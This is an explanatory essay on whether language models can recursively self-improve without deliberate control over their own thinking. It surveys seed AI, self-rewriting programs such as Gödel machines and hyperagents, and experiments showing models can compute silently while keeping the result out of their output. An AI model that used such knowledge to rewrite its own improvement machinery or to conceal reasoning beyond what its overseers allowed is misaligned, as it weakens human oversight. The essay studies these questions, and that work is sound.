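# Can AI models improve themselves without deliberate control over their own thinking?

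## What do "self-improvement" and "control over thinking" mean?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains. The idea dates from the 1960s but stayed speculative for decades, because no machine could do a useful share of the work of building its successor. That had changed by September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, credited Claude with leading 26% of its model research and development. Anthropic used "leading" to mean that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

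Some authors doubt that such a process can get far on its own. They argue that language models have little deliberate control over their own thinking, and that a system without this control cannot keep improving its thinking. "Thinking" here means the computation between a question and an answer, whether or not any experience goes with it. The strength of the argument depends heavily on what "self-improvement" and "control" mean, and people on both sides use these words in several senses.

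### How a language model computes and learns

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training consists of adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights hold what the model has learned. Except in some experimental methods, they don't change while people use the model.

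Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each layer computes its values from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). One trip through the layers is called a single pass. Activations depend on the text as well as the weights, so they change with every prompt. Within a pass, later layers can build on the results of earlier ones but cannot send anything back to be reworked.

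To produce more than one token, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The model can therefore write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and each step becomes input for later passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique with significant recent gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. The written steps are part of the computation, but they are not a full record of it, because the activations behind each token are not written out.

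Training usually starts with the model predicting the next token across a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task and a verifier, such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model, scores the attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of text that scored well. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the variant behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics, in which a program automatically checks whether an answer is right. In each case, the algorithm that changes the weights runs outside the model.

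### Improving at a task and improving at improving

The standard argument for recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

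Chalmers (2010) sets out the steps of the argument in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design a machine that is more intelligent than they are. It will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so the second must be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and each one after it. Chalmers adds that the sequence appears only if every machine does what it is capable of. Disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention, which he calls "defeaters", could all interrupt it.

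Good's argument requires one ability, skill at designing machines, and does not mention insight into one's own thinking. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), comes a little closer. In it, he imagined that people would educate a machine, "teach it its own construction" and then ask it for a larger and more economical design. The machine would still get this knowledge from its makers, much as an engineer gets it from a blueprint, and not by looking inward.

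The argument works because the task in question is machine design. Most tasks are not like that. A model that gets better at translating Portuguese has gained little that would help anyone build the next model. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, make the distinction precise by writing one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\,\Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

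X is what changes at version k. It might be a single output, the weights, or the harness, which is the code around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. Φ is the feedback. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. If the improver stays the same from round to round, the process is ordinary optimisation, even if X keeps getting better for a long time. The process becomes recursive when the gains also improve the improver.

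A program might ask a model for a hundred versions of a sorting routine, time them all, keep the fastest and ask for a hundred variations on that one. This is an outer loop, a procedure outside the model's own thinking that tries variants, scores them and keeps or trains on the best. The routines get faster, but the loop itself stays the same. If the developers also retrain the model on the winning routines, and the retrained model proposes better variants, then part of the system doing the improving has improved too. The two cases can look alike from outside for quite a while, so Liu and colleagues warn that a series of ever-better agents does not establish recursion, since a fixed update strategy might have produced all of them.

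Other papers classify self-improvement differently. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a scheme that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. Its lowest level is self-modification without improvement, as when a virus rewrites its own code. "Weak" recursive self-improvement optimises performance within a fixed algorithm and runs into diminishing returns, while the "strong" form improves the ability to improve. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, from an open-ended kind, in which it also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers are about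 the bounded kind.

AI companies tend to define self-improvement by autonomy. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Under a looser definition, self-improvement has been under way for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that researchers already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

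Autonomy and compounding are separate properties, though. If a laboratory's models speed up work on their successors, the gains compound even if a person approves every step. A program that tunes the same setting unattended for a year is autonomous, but its gains don't compound. The definition at the start of this section, gains that make further gains easier, concerns only compounding.

### Monitoring and control

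Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition, and divide it into monitoring and control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as a loop. In monitoring, a person or system judges its own uncertainty, performance or progress. In control, it uses those judgements, for example to plan, change strategy or move effort elsewhere.

Monitoring and control can occur separately. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, takes this point from the psychologists Nelson and Narens, who set out the framework in 1990. A student who senses that an answer is wrong and hands it in anyway is monitoring without controlling. Control without monitoring is a blanket policy, such as a model attaching the same warning to every answer, right or wrong. The benchmark adapts an experiment in which people answer questions and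 then choose whether to volunteer or withhold each answer. It scores models on how well these choices track accuracy, and a confident-sounding self-report earns no credit unless the choices fit it.

For language models, introspective monitoring means detecting or reporting one's own internal states, and introspective control means changing those states, or one's reasoning, on purpose. Evidence that a model can monitor its states is not evidence that it can control them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can contain signs of how good an answer is without those signs reliably affecting what it does next. Liu and colleagues' metacognition survey notes that much of the AI literature uses "metacognition" for any round of reflection and revision, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. A model may produce a better second draft just by reading its first.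 The survey also holds that metacognition can operate without consciousness, so the question of self-improvement can be debated without settling whether models are conscious.

### What is there to control?

The narrowest target of control is a model's activations during a single forward pass. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to copy out a sentence about trains while keeping the concept "citrus" active internally. The experimenter then measures the activations, because the copied text would be the same whether or not the model kept the concept active. A model that could activate the concept and stop on request would have introspective control in the strictest sense.

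A model might also control the course of its written chain of thought. For example, halfway through a proof, it might write that induction is not working and that a counterexample may be easier to find. Later forward passes take that sentence as input, and the reasoning changes direction. Online steering means changing the course of one's thinking while it is under way. To do this, the model needs some way to tell that an approach is failing, but it doesn't need special access to its activations, because its earlier steps are in the text.

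Self-improvement can also involve the learning process, which covers what to practise, in what order and against which standard. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates what a system has learned from how it learns, which includes its strategy for acquiring data, its training objective and the criteria for evaluating the result. These decisions shape every later pass, and whoever makes them can work from test scores without seeing the model's internals, much as a violin teacher plans a pupil's practice from what she hears. For a language model, the decisions could be made by people, a fixed program, another model, or the same model working as an agent with access to its own training code.

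Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence about one of these targets as evidence about another. Models can barely adjust their activations on request, and some writers conclude from this that they could never direct their own learning. Others conclude that models can inspect their own internals because models catch errors in their written reasoning. Both conclusions need a further argument, which is often missing.

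### The claim as an argument

Chalmers recommends setting out a speculative thesis as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents can see exactly what they would have to deny. For the claim about control, the result is short:

1. Sustained self-improvement requires control over one's own thinking.
2. Language models have little control over their own thinking.
3. So there is a cap on their self-improvement.

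Zhang and colleagues defend a version of the first premise in which the proposed requirement is introspection. The second premise has to be tested by measurement. The conclusion follows only if "control over one's own thinking" means the same thing in both premises. The table shows how much the premises change with the target.

| Target of control | What premise 1 asserts | What premise 2 asserts |
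|---|---|---|
| Activations in a single pass | A system must be able to set its own internal states on purpose | Models can seldom do so on request |
| Course of a chain of thought | A system must be able to notice and leave a bad line of reasoning | Models often fail to |
| Learning process | A system must choose well what to practise and how | Models do not make this choice, or make it badly |

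In the top row, the first premise is a strong claim about what improvement requires, and it needs a good deal of support. In the bottom row, it is close to common sense, since practice has to aim at something. But the second premise then becomes partly a claim about how AI companies currently divide the work, with people still making most of these choices. An argument that uses the bottom row's version of the first premise, but supports the second premise with evidence for the top row's version, will sound stronger than it is.

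The word "self" is also ambiguous. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and what counts as outside help depends on the answer. An outer loop that picks the model's training problems is outside help if the self is only the model, but it is part of the self if the self includes the harness and the training code. In the second case, the system may control its learning even though the model inside it controls very little.

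"Cap" is ambiguous too. It can mean any of the following:

- A ceiling, where gains stop however long the process runs. Example: a model retrained on its own answers improves for three rounds and then scores the same in every later round.
- A slower rate, where gains continue but some part of the process holds them back. Example: if human review takes a tenth of each development cycle and never speeds up, the cycle can never run more than ten times as fast.
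- Continued dependence on outside help, where gains continue only while someone supplies what the system lacks. Example: AI systems write the code and run the experiments, but people go on choosing the research directions.

Dependence on people and a ceiling on improvement have very different consequences for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. AI that depends on people could still improve very quickly. Anthropic considers it likely that people will still set directions and judge results while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. A ceiling would prevent a takeoff if it were just above today's models, but not if it were far above human ability.

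The senses are also easy to confuse. In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he thought it more likely that there was none. He added that the ceiling might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. A limit that outside help can lift is a case of dependence, even if machines on their own would stop improving just as they would at a true ceiling.

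## Why might self-improvement require control over thinking?

Trial and error can improve things that nobody understands. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. So anyone defending the argument's first premise, that sustained self-improvement requires control over one's own thinking, has to explain why trial and error would not be enough for AI. The three most notable attempts draw on engineering, the psychology of learning and the theory of computation, and each implies that self-improvement requires control over something different.

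### Seed AI and the weakness of blind search

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and so improve recursively. It would start out primitive but complete, and would use whatever intelligence it had to help redesign its own parts. He contrasted this with evolution, which he described as design and testing without intelligence. Mutations randomly change single genetic "letters". Selection tests only whole organisms, and it favours what worked in past environments, with no reasoning about future ones.

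Such a process gets stuck when several changes help together but each does harm alone. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter codons, which specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Reassigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also garble every existing gene that uses the codon, which would kill almost any complex organism. The reassignment would work only if millions of other changes replaced the codon in those genes at the same moment. People often plan coordinated changes, but evolution can usually reach them only through a series of steps that are each beneficial on their own.

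Yudkowsky expected self-understanding to remove this obstacle, and he divided self-understanding into stages. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite code but can't change the underlying algorithm. A more advanced AI would understand the purpose of a piece of code and could replace it with a different algorithm that does the same job. At the highest stage, the AI could connect an abstract theory of intelligence to what it observes of its own thinking, and connect those observations to particular lines of source code. It could then invent a new mental process and integrate it with its existing ones.

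Introspection is the middle link in that chain. Yudkowsky thought AI could be much better at it than people, who cannot watch themselves form a memory or strengthen a skill. He imagined an AI noticing that one of its subprocesses produces useful thoughts in certain situations when given extra computing power, and then supplying that power whenever such a situation comes up, which would be introspective control in a full sense.

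The expected benefit of all this was a process that could keep finding improvements. A compiler applies a fixed set of routines and stops once they find nothing more to improve. A seed AI that became more intelligent would find improvements it had missed before. Whether it could continue indefinitely would depend on whether each gain in intelligence revealed enough improvements to produce the next gain.

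Yudkowsky conceded that, in theory, the process might not need general intelligence to start, because evolution "managed without it". But evolution took a very long time, so his argument can be read as supporting a cap on the speed of improvement. It doesn't establish how much slower improvement would be without general intelligence.

The contrast between blind search and self-understanding also leaves out much of what AI developers now do. When an outer loop prompts a language model to improve a program, the model takes the old version as input and can change twenty interdependent functions at once. The loop may only score the results, but the model draws on extensive knowledge of code to produce its proposals. None of this requires the model to observe its own thinking. Yudkowsky came close to saying so when he wrote that a weak AI's trouble understanding itself is just one case of its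 trouble understanding any complex system.

Yudkowsky was also picturing a mind whose parts somebody had designed. A language model has few designed parts. Its code is short, and its abilities lie mainly in billions of weights that no engineer chose. Researchers cannot explain most of what the weights do, yet they have improved successive generations of models by changing the data, the training procedure and the size of the network, then testing the result. Yudkowsky later stopped regarding the chapter's theory as useful for building AI. His point about coordinated change still holds, but making such changes requires skill at design, which Good's argument also relied on.

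### Agents that manage their own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents must control how they learn. An agent here is a language model with tools and memory that acts on its own over many steps. Their example of doing this well is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She has endurance but little agility, so she plans her drills accordingly, tracks how many of her passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practice alone stops helping. She uses what they call metacognitive knowledge (of her strengths, the sport's demands and the ways to train), metacognitive planning (choosing what to learn and how) and metacognitive evaluation (checking whether the plan works and revising it).

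The learner doesn't have to do this work itself. In an extrinsic loop, people decide in advance which tasks the agent practises, how it learns from them and what counts as success, while in an intrinsic loop the agent makes those decisions as it learns. Liu and van der Schaar argue that a process can be intrinsic even if a programmer told the agent to reflect, because all agents owe their start to people and the label depends on who makes the decisions during learning.

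Liu and van der Schaar expect extrinsic loops to fail when an agent moves to a new domain or outgrows the loop. A loop that retrains a model on solutions with correct answers suits mathematics but may not help with fine motor skills, so people have to design another. An agent can outgrow a loop much as an athlete outgrows simple corrections, which help a beginner far more than an expert. Liu and van der Schaar cite evidence that fixed loops become less effective once an agent is better at solving problems than at judging solutions.

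They then look at three existing systems. They consider STaR, which retrains a model on its own successful reasoning, almost wholly extrinsic, because its designers set the method and the order of the tasks, and the model neither tracks its progress nor adapts the procedure. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, directs more of its own learning. It saves new skills as short Python programs, keeps track of what it can do and picks its next goal to match. It outperformed versions with fixed guidance, including one that followed an expert's curriculum. But the way Voyager learns skills never changes. The last system, Generative Agents, simulates characters who draw general conclusions from their experiences and plan their days around them. It was built to produce lifelike behaviour, so it is weak evidence about gains in ability.

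Liu and van der Schaar tentatively infer from these cases that agents with more intrinsic control make more sustained progress, but say that confirming this will take "rigorous, systematic studies". They are right to be cautious, because the three systems differ in their tasks, goals and much else, so a difference in progress could have many causes. The comparison within Voyager is cleaner, but it covers one game and mainly tests who should choose the next task.

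If fixed loops do fail in both situations, someone or something has to change the loop. People mostly do this now, and if they continue to, self-improvement would depend on outside help but would not have a ceiling. Code can also make the loop changeable. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put an agent's improvement procedure into the same editable program as the rest of the agent, so that the agent could rewrite the procedure while its language model stayed frozen. If an agent outgrows its loop because it can no longer judge its own solutions, letting it plan its own curriculum will not help much, because it needs a better verifier, whether a person or the agent decides to get one.

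Liu and van der Schaar also suggest developing good self-management by running many learning processes in parallel and favouring the agents that improve most effectively. If that works, an outer loop can produce control over learning, so it would be odd to call that control a condition for the loop's success.

In this version, self-improvement requires control over the learning process, and most of the information needed for that control is in scores and logs. Liu and van der Schaar note that an agent that reviews its learning can often see more than one that reviews a single attempt, because it can judge a plan by its long-term effect on progress. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents revise their own code using records from earlier revisions. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) reduces metacognition to a rule that picks which change to evaluate and then accepts or rejects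 it on limited evidence.

Liu and van der Schaar favour dividing control between people and the agent, though. For instance, people could set the goals and limits, and the agent could manage its learning within them. They think an agent with wholly intrinsic control could get caught in unproductive learning or drift away from human values. They conclude that some intrinsic control is essential, which is much weaker than claiming that a system must steer its own thinking alone.

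### The introspection threshold

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues look for a firmer basis in mathematics. They begin with John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. Machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, whereas living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. Von Neumann suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler things, while larger ones can build things as complex as themselves or more so.

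His design for a self-copying machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that holds a blueprint of all three. The copier first duplicates the tape. The constructor then reads one copy and builds a new machine from loose parts, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. Because the machine both follows the blueprint as instructions and copies it without interpreting it, the blueprint does not have to contain a blueprint of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

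The software equivalent is a quine, a program that prints its own source code by constructing it. The trick also works in English:

> Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up writing out the whole line, quotation included.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result behind such tricks, his second recursion theorem. Take any procedure $f$ that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. Then there is a program $e$ for which

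$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Here $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes, and $\simeq$ means that the two programs give the same output for every input. So $e$ behaves exactly like the program that $f$ makes from $e$. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own source code, and the program can use that code in any way. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own code.

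Zhang and colleagues consider a program that runs a simulation of itself. The simulation has to stop after some number of steps, $T$, because the theorem covers only procedures that always finish. They then add an evaluator, $V$, which judges the simulated run, and a modifier, $M$, which rewrites the code in response. If $f_T$ stands for the simulation, the program $e$ produces a successor

$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

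and the successor can do the same again. This loop is what the authors mean by introspective self-improvement. Unlike introspection in the everyday sense, it involves no glimpse of a passing thought.

They prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program through some series of self-modifications, so it can change every part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. Conversely, they prove that if a finite program can compute and carry out any change to any part of itself, and gets none of its own code from outside, it must contain a description of itself and the machinery to decode that description.

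The converse follows because one change the program can make is no change at all. In that case, to write out its successor, it has to write out its own complete text. A finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part, so the program must store the text in encoded form and expand it, as a quine does. This proof assumes that each version writes out the next one in full, which a program that edits one line of a file in place does not need to do.

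These theorems concern a system's power to make any change to itself, and steady improvement does not obviously require that much. A chess program that could alter only the way it scores positions might still improve for a long time. Zhang and colleagues go further than the theorems and conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the introspective structure. They call their verdict that current language models fall short "an architectural assessment" and say it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They base it on features of the models, such as the lack of access to their own weights while they run and the limited computation in a single pass.

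Zhang and colleagues cite self-improvement loops that level off after a few rounds as evidence that models are below the threshold. But they also say that model collapse, the decay of models trained on successive generations of model output, would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. A plateau alone therefore cannot show that a lack of introspection caused it.

Zhang and colleagues describe how von Neumann's self-copying machines could improve through random errors. Descendants inherit the errors in a machine's blueprint, and selection can build more sophisticated machines from the useful errors. These machines need to copy a description reliably, but none of them simulates itself or chooses its changes. In an appendix, however, Zhang and colleagues count blind mutation as a form of degeneration. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless the appendix is about systems that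 cannot copy themselves or that face no selection. Neither condition applies to AI models in an outer loop, because computers copy software exactly and the loop selects among versions.

### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious design for a program that rewrites itself is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal, in the form of a utility function. The search goes through candidate rewrites until it finds one for which it can prove that

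$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite the search might later find. So if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes is the machine's best available choice, not just an improvement on the present code. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine will make up for the time it takes to install the change, whatever the exact utilities are.

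Zhang and colleagues prove that their introspective program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine if its evaluator accepts only proofs of this kind and its modifier is a suitable proof searcher. It then inherits the guarantee that each rewrite is the best available. This result applies only to that special version of the program. Practical systems, they note, have replaced proof with statistical tests. The reason is that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. A real machine must also ignore improvements it cannot prove in the time and memory it has.

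The Gödel machine gets its self-knowledge from its programmers, who write the description of its hardware and code into the axioms. Schmidhuber sees "no fundamental problem" in this, because software can include a program that prints the software. It is harder for the machine to observe its own memory as it runs. One instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the current proof as an established fact, but some contents change during the reading. For instance, the pointer that marks the current instruction changes many times before the machine finishes reading it. The instruction therefore first checks whether that part of memory will stay the same while it is read, and does nothing if it won't. The machine can work out some of the missing values by analysing its code, but it may be unable to find others. This idealised self-improver therefore has incomplete knowledge of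 its own changing states, yet the optimality theorem still holds.

### Would files of code and weights be enough?

None of these arguments requires that a model be able to keep "citrus" active on request. Yudkowsky's seed AI comes closest, since it directs computing power among its own mental processes, but its main advantage is knowledge of its design. Liu and van der Schaar call for control over learning. The formal argument requires an adequate description of the system and the means to run and rewrite it.

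An agent's code, training scripts and weights are ordinary files, so a program with permission to open them has a complete description of the agent without any introspection. The system can also simulate itself easily by starting a copy, giving it test problems and recording what happens. Because the copy is the same system, the simulation contains no modelling error. Test scores can serve as the evaluator and a text editor as the modifier.

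Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that a system given its own code by the environment needs no reflective structure, but is not autonomous because it still depends on external scaffolding. That dependence is slight, however, and self-reproducing systems have it too. A quine needs an interpreter to run it, and von Neumann's machine needs a practically unlimited supply of parts around it. Zhang and colleagues accept that someone has to decide where a system ends and its support begins. If the system includes the computer that stores its files, it may count as self-contained. Depending on a hard disk is also very different from depending on human researchers, because it need not slow improvement and does not require a person to take part.

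The weights raise a more serious problem. The model cannot read its own weights directly, because they are far larger than the amount of text it can take in at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that rewrites its code but not the model inside it changes only part of itself. They add that a network could represent its own weights only approximately, and that the errors would build up from round to round. This is a fair worry about a network that tries to represent its weights in its own activations, but less so about a system with ordinary tools. Stored weights are finite strings of digits, which a program can copy, compare and alter exactly.

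An AI system with access to its own weights may still be a long way from understanding how it works. A woman with a complete printout of her genome would not know which letters to change to improve her memory, and a file of weights is not much more helpful to an AI system or to anyone else. Yudkowsky's version of the premise is stronger than the formal one in this respect, because he asked for understanding and not just a description. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could maintain a summary of its abilities and typical failures, but warn that changes based on a summary may neglect whatever it leaves out.

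Introspective control may not fill the gap. A model that could activate "citrus" at will would still not know which of its weights make it bad at long-range planning. Finding that out would require experiments on the network, which another program or a second copy of the model could run. Zhang and colleagues cite a criterion on which introspection is genuine only if it gives a system information about its own states more reliably or with fewer resources than an outside observer would need. Such an ability would be valuable, and its absence might well slow self-improvement. Showing that it is indispensable would require finding information that a system needs and that no amount of outside testing could provide.

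Even a system with a perfect description of itself could not always tell which changes are improvements. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if some programs meet a performance target and others do not, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it meets the target. A self-improving system therefore has to rely on limited trials and some standard for judging them. They accept that an external reward can provide this standard, but the system then depends on an outside judge. The Gödel machine also depends on outside judgment at the start, because its programmers write its first utility function.

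## How much control do current models have over their own thinking?

The argument's second premise is that language models have little control over their own thinking. Several groups have tested this since 2025. The more informative experiments measure the models' activations. Asking the models would not settle the question, because their training text includes many people's descriptions of how they concentrate or clear their minds. A model can therefore give a convincing account of mental effort regardless of what is happening in its activations.

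### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In another version of the prompt, he told them not to think about the word. He first published the experiment in October 2025, and much of the later work responds to it.

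To compare the activations in the two versions, the experimenter needs a pattern that stands for aquariums. The usual method is to record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about aquariums" and subtract the average for many other words. What remains is a list of numbers called a concept vector. If $v$ is the concept vector and $h$ is the model's activations at one layer while it copies one token, their similarity is

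$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Concept vectors for unrelated words serve as a baseline.

All nine models represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. This gap appeared mostly in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. It spiked on some tokens of the sentence, with no obvious pattern. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction.

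In Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the experiment, the representation faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had practically no influence on the output. In the older Claude 3 models, it remained through the last layer, which makes it look more like an impulse to say the word.

Lindsey also tested whether a word like "don't" simply weakens the effect of the words next to it. These prompts mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase but contained no instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap was much smaller or disappeared, so the models were responding to the instruction in the original prompts, not just to the positive or negative wording.

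This is introspective control in the narrow sense, but a simple mechanism may be enough to produce it. The web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests one. A language model has components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them would carry a trace of "aquariums" into the copied sentence anyway. The instruction would only have to tag certain tokens as worth more attention. Models presumably learned this tagging to handle ordinary requests to talk about a topic, and "think about" uses it too. On this account, the model doesn't need to be aware of its own states.

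### What an instruction can reach

The concept vector shows whether a word is present somewhere in the activations. It does not show whether the model can do anything with it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of the activations that a model can report and reason with. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the matrix

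$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the last layer's activations at the same token or any later one ($t'$). $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tokens and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a model's activations by this averaged matrix and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are words the activations would incline the model to say if the occasion arose, and they may be quite different from the word it is about to write.

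Only about 25 of these word-linked patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The rest includes a lot of bookkeeping, such as a pattern for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

The word-linked part has an outsized role in silent reasoning, though. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 activates "spider" in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the matching answer on 70% of 50 such questions. Other processing works without these patterns. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish.

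Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the copying task with the lens. Sonnet 4.5 had to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and partway through "crookedly" the top word across a range of layers was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers, and it still copied the sentence as before. So a model can do a short calculation on request and keep it out of its output, which is much more than holding a word in mind. Silent counting was less reliable. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to track the width of lines of text, the top-ranked numbers were right between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on how the request was worded.

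However, much of the effect comes from the word merely appearing in the prompt. In the citrus and arithmetic tasks, mentioning the target without any instruction put it at the top of the list on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target left it at about the same level as a mention alone, much as people who try not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant to the task worked better, reducing its presence well below that level in every model, though not eliminating it. The clearest evidence of control in these tests is therefore that models can reduce a concept's presence, but even this depends on how the instruction is worded.

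Instructions also seem to change how a model labels something more than how it processes it. In one test, researchers showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. But the researchers had also built a detector for Python code from the activations that remained after removing the word-linked part, and its reading hardly changed, so the model apparently still processed the code as JavaScript. The same happened when they asked the model to imagine a different verb tense, part of speech or capitalisation. In all four cases, the detector's reading stayed within about one standard deviation of its starting point, while genuine examples moved it by three to six.

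A model can also hold only a limited amount at once. It could keep two unrelated concepts active with little trouble. When it had to keep one concept active while doing the sum, the answer came near the top of the list on 72% of trials, down from 95% when it only had to do the sum.

### Does control increase with model size?

If control over activations improved steadily as models grew, the second premise would soon be out of date, but the evidence for such a trend is mixed. In the tests with the lens, the requested concept tended to appear more often in larger Claude models. In Lindsey's experiment, however, the gap between "think" and "don't think" was typically wider in earlier and less capable models. Other researchers have since repeated his experiment on 14 open-weight models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. They found the gap in every model and no clear trend with size. Because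 even models with fewer than a billion weights showed the gap, they suspected simple attention tagging rather than metacognition.

These findings may be compatible, because the two methods measure different things. A concept vector covers everything in the activations that goes with a concept, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the word-linked part accounts for only 6–7% of its variance, or about a quarter of its length ($\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$). If larger models were better at activating just this part, the similarity score would rise only about a quarter as much as it would from an equally large change along the whole vector. An improvement that is obvious through the lens could therefore easily be lost in the noise of the similarity score.

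The comparisons differ too. The "think" and "don't think" prompts both contain the word, so the gap between them excludes any effect of merely mentioning it. The lens tests compare a prompt that has an instruction with one that has none and a target rate near zero, so part of their trend could come from larger models reacting more strongly to any mention of a word. Two of the three tasks also require skill. A larger model may have "seven" active more often because it is better at mental arithmetic, even if it has no more control over its activations than a small one.

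Differences in wording are a less likely explanation. The researchers who tested the 14 open models also tried the instructions from the lens experiments, which gave no more control by the concept-vector measure than the original instructions. The choice of models may matter, since the Claude models differ in many ways besides size and the open families contain only a few models each. Running both measures on the same models would do much to settle the question. For now, it seems more likely that larger models are better at using a concept they are holding than that they have more control over their activations in general.

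### Finding the right internal state by trial and error

So far, the prompt has always specified what to think about. A system trying to improve its own thinking might have a harder problem, because it might learn that some internal state leads to better results without knowing which one. It would then have to find that state by experiment.

People can do something like this in neurofeedback experiments. A volunteer lies in a brain scanner and tries to make a circle on a screen grow. The circle's size depends on a pattern of brain activity, but nobody tells the volunteer which pattern. Over many trials, people learn to produce it.

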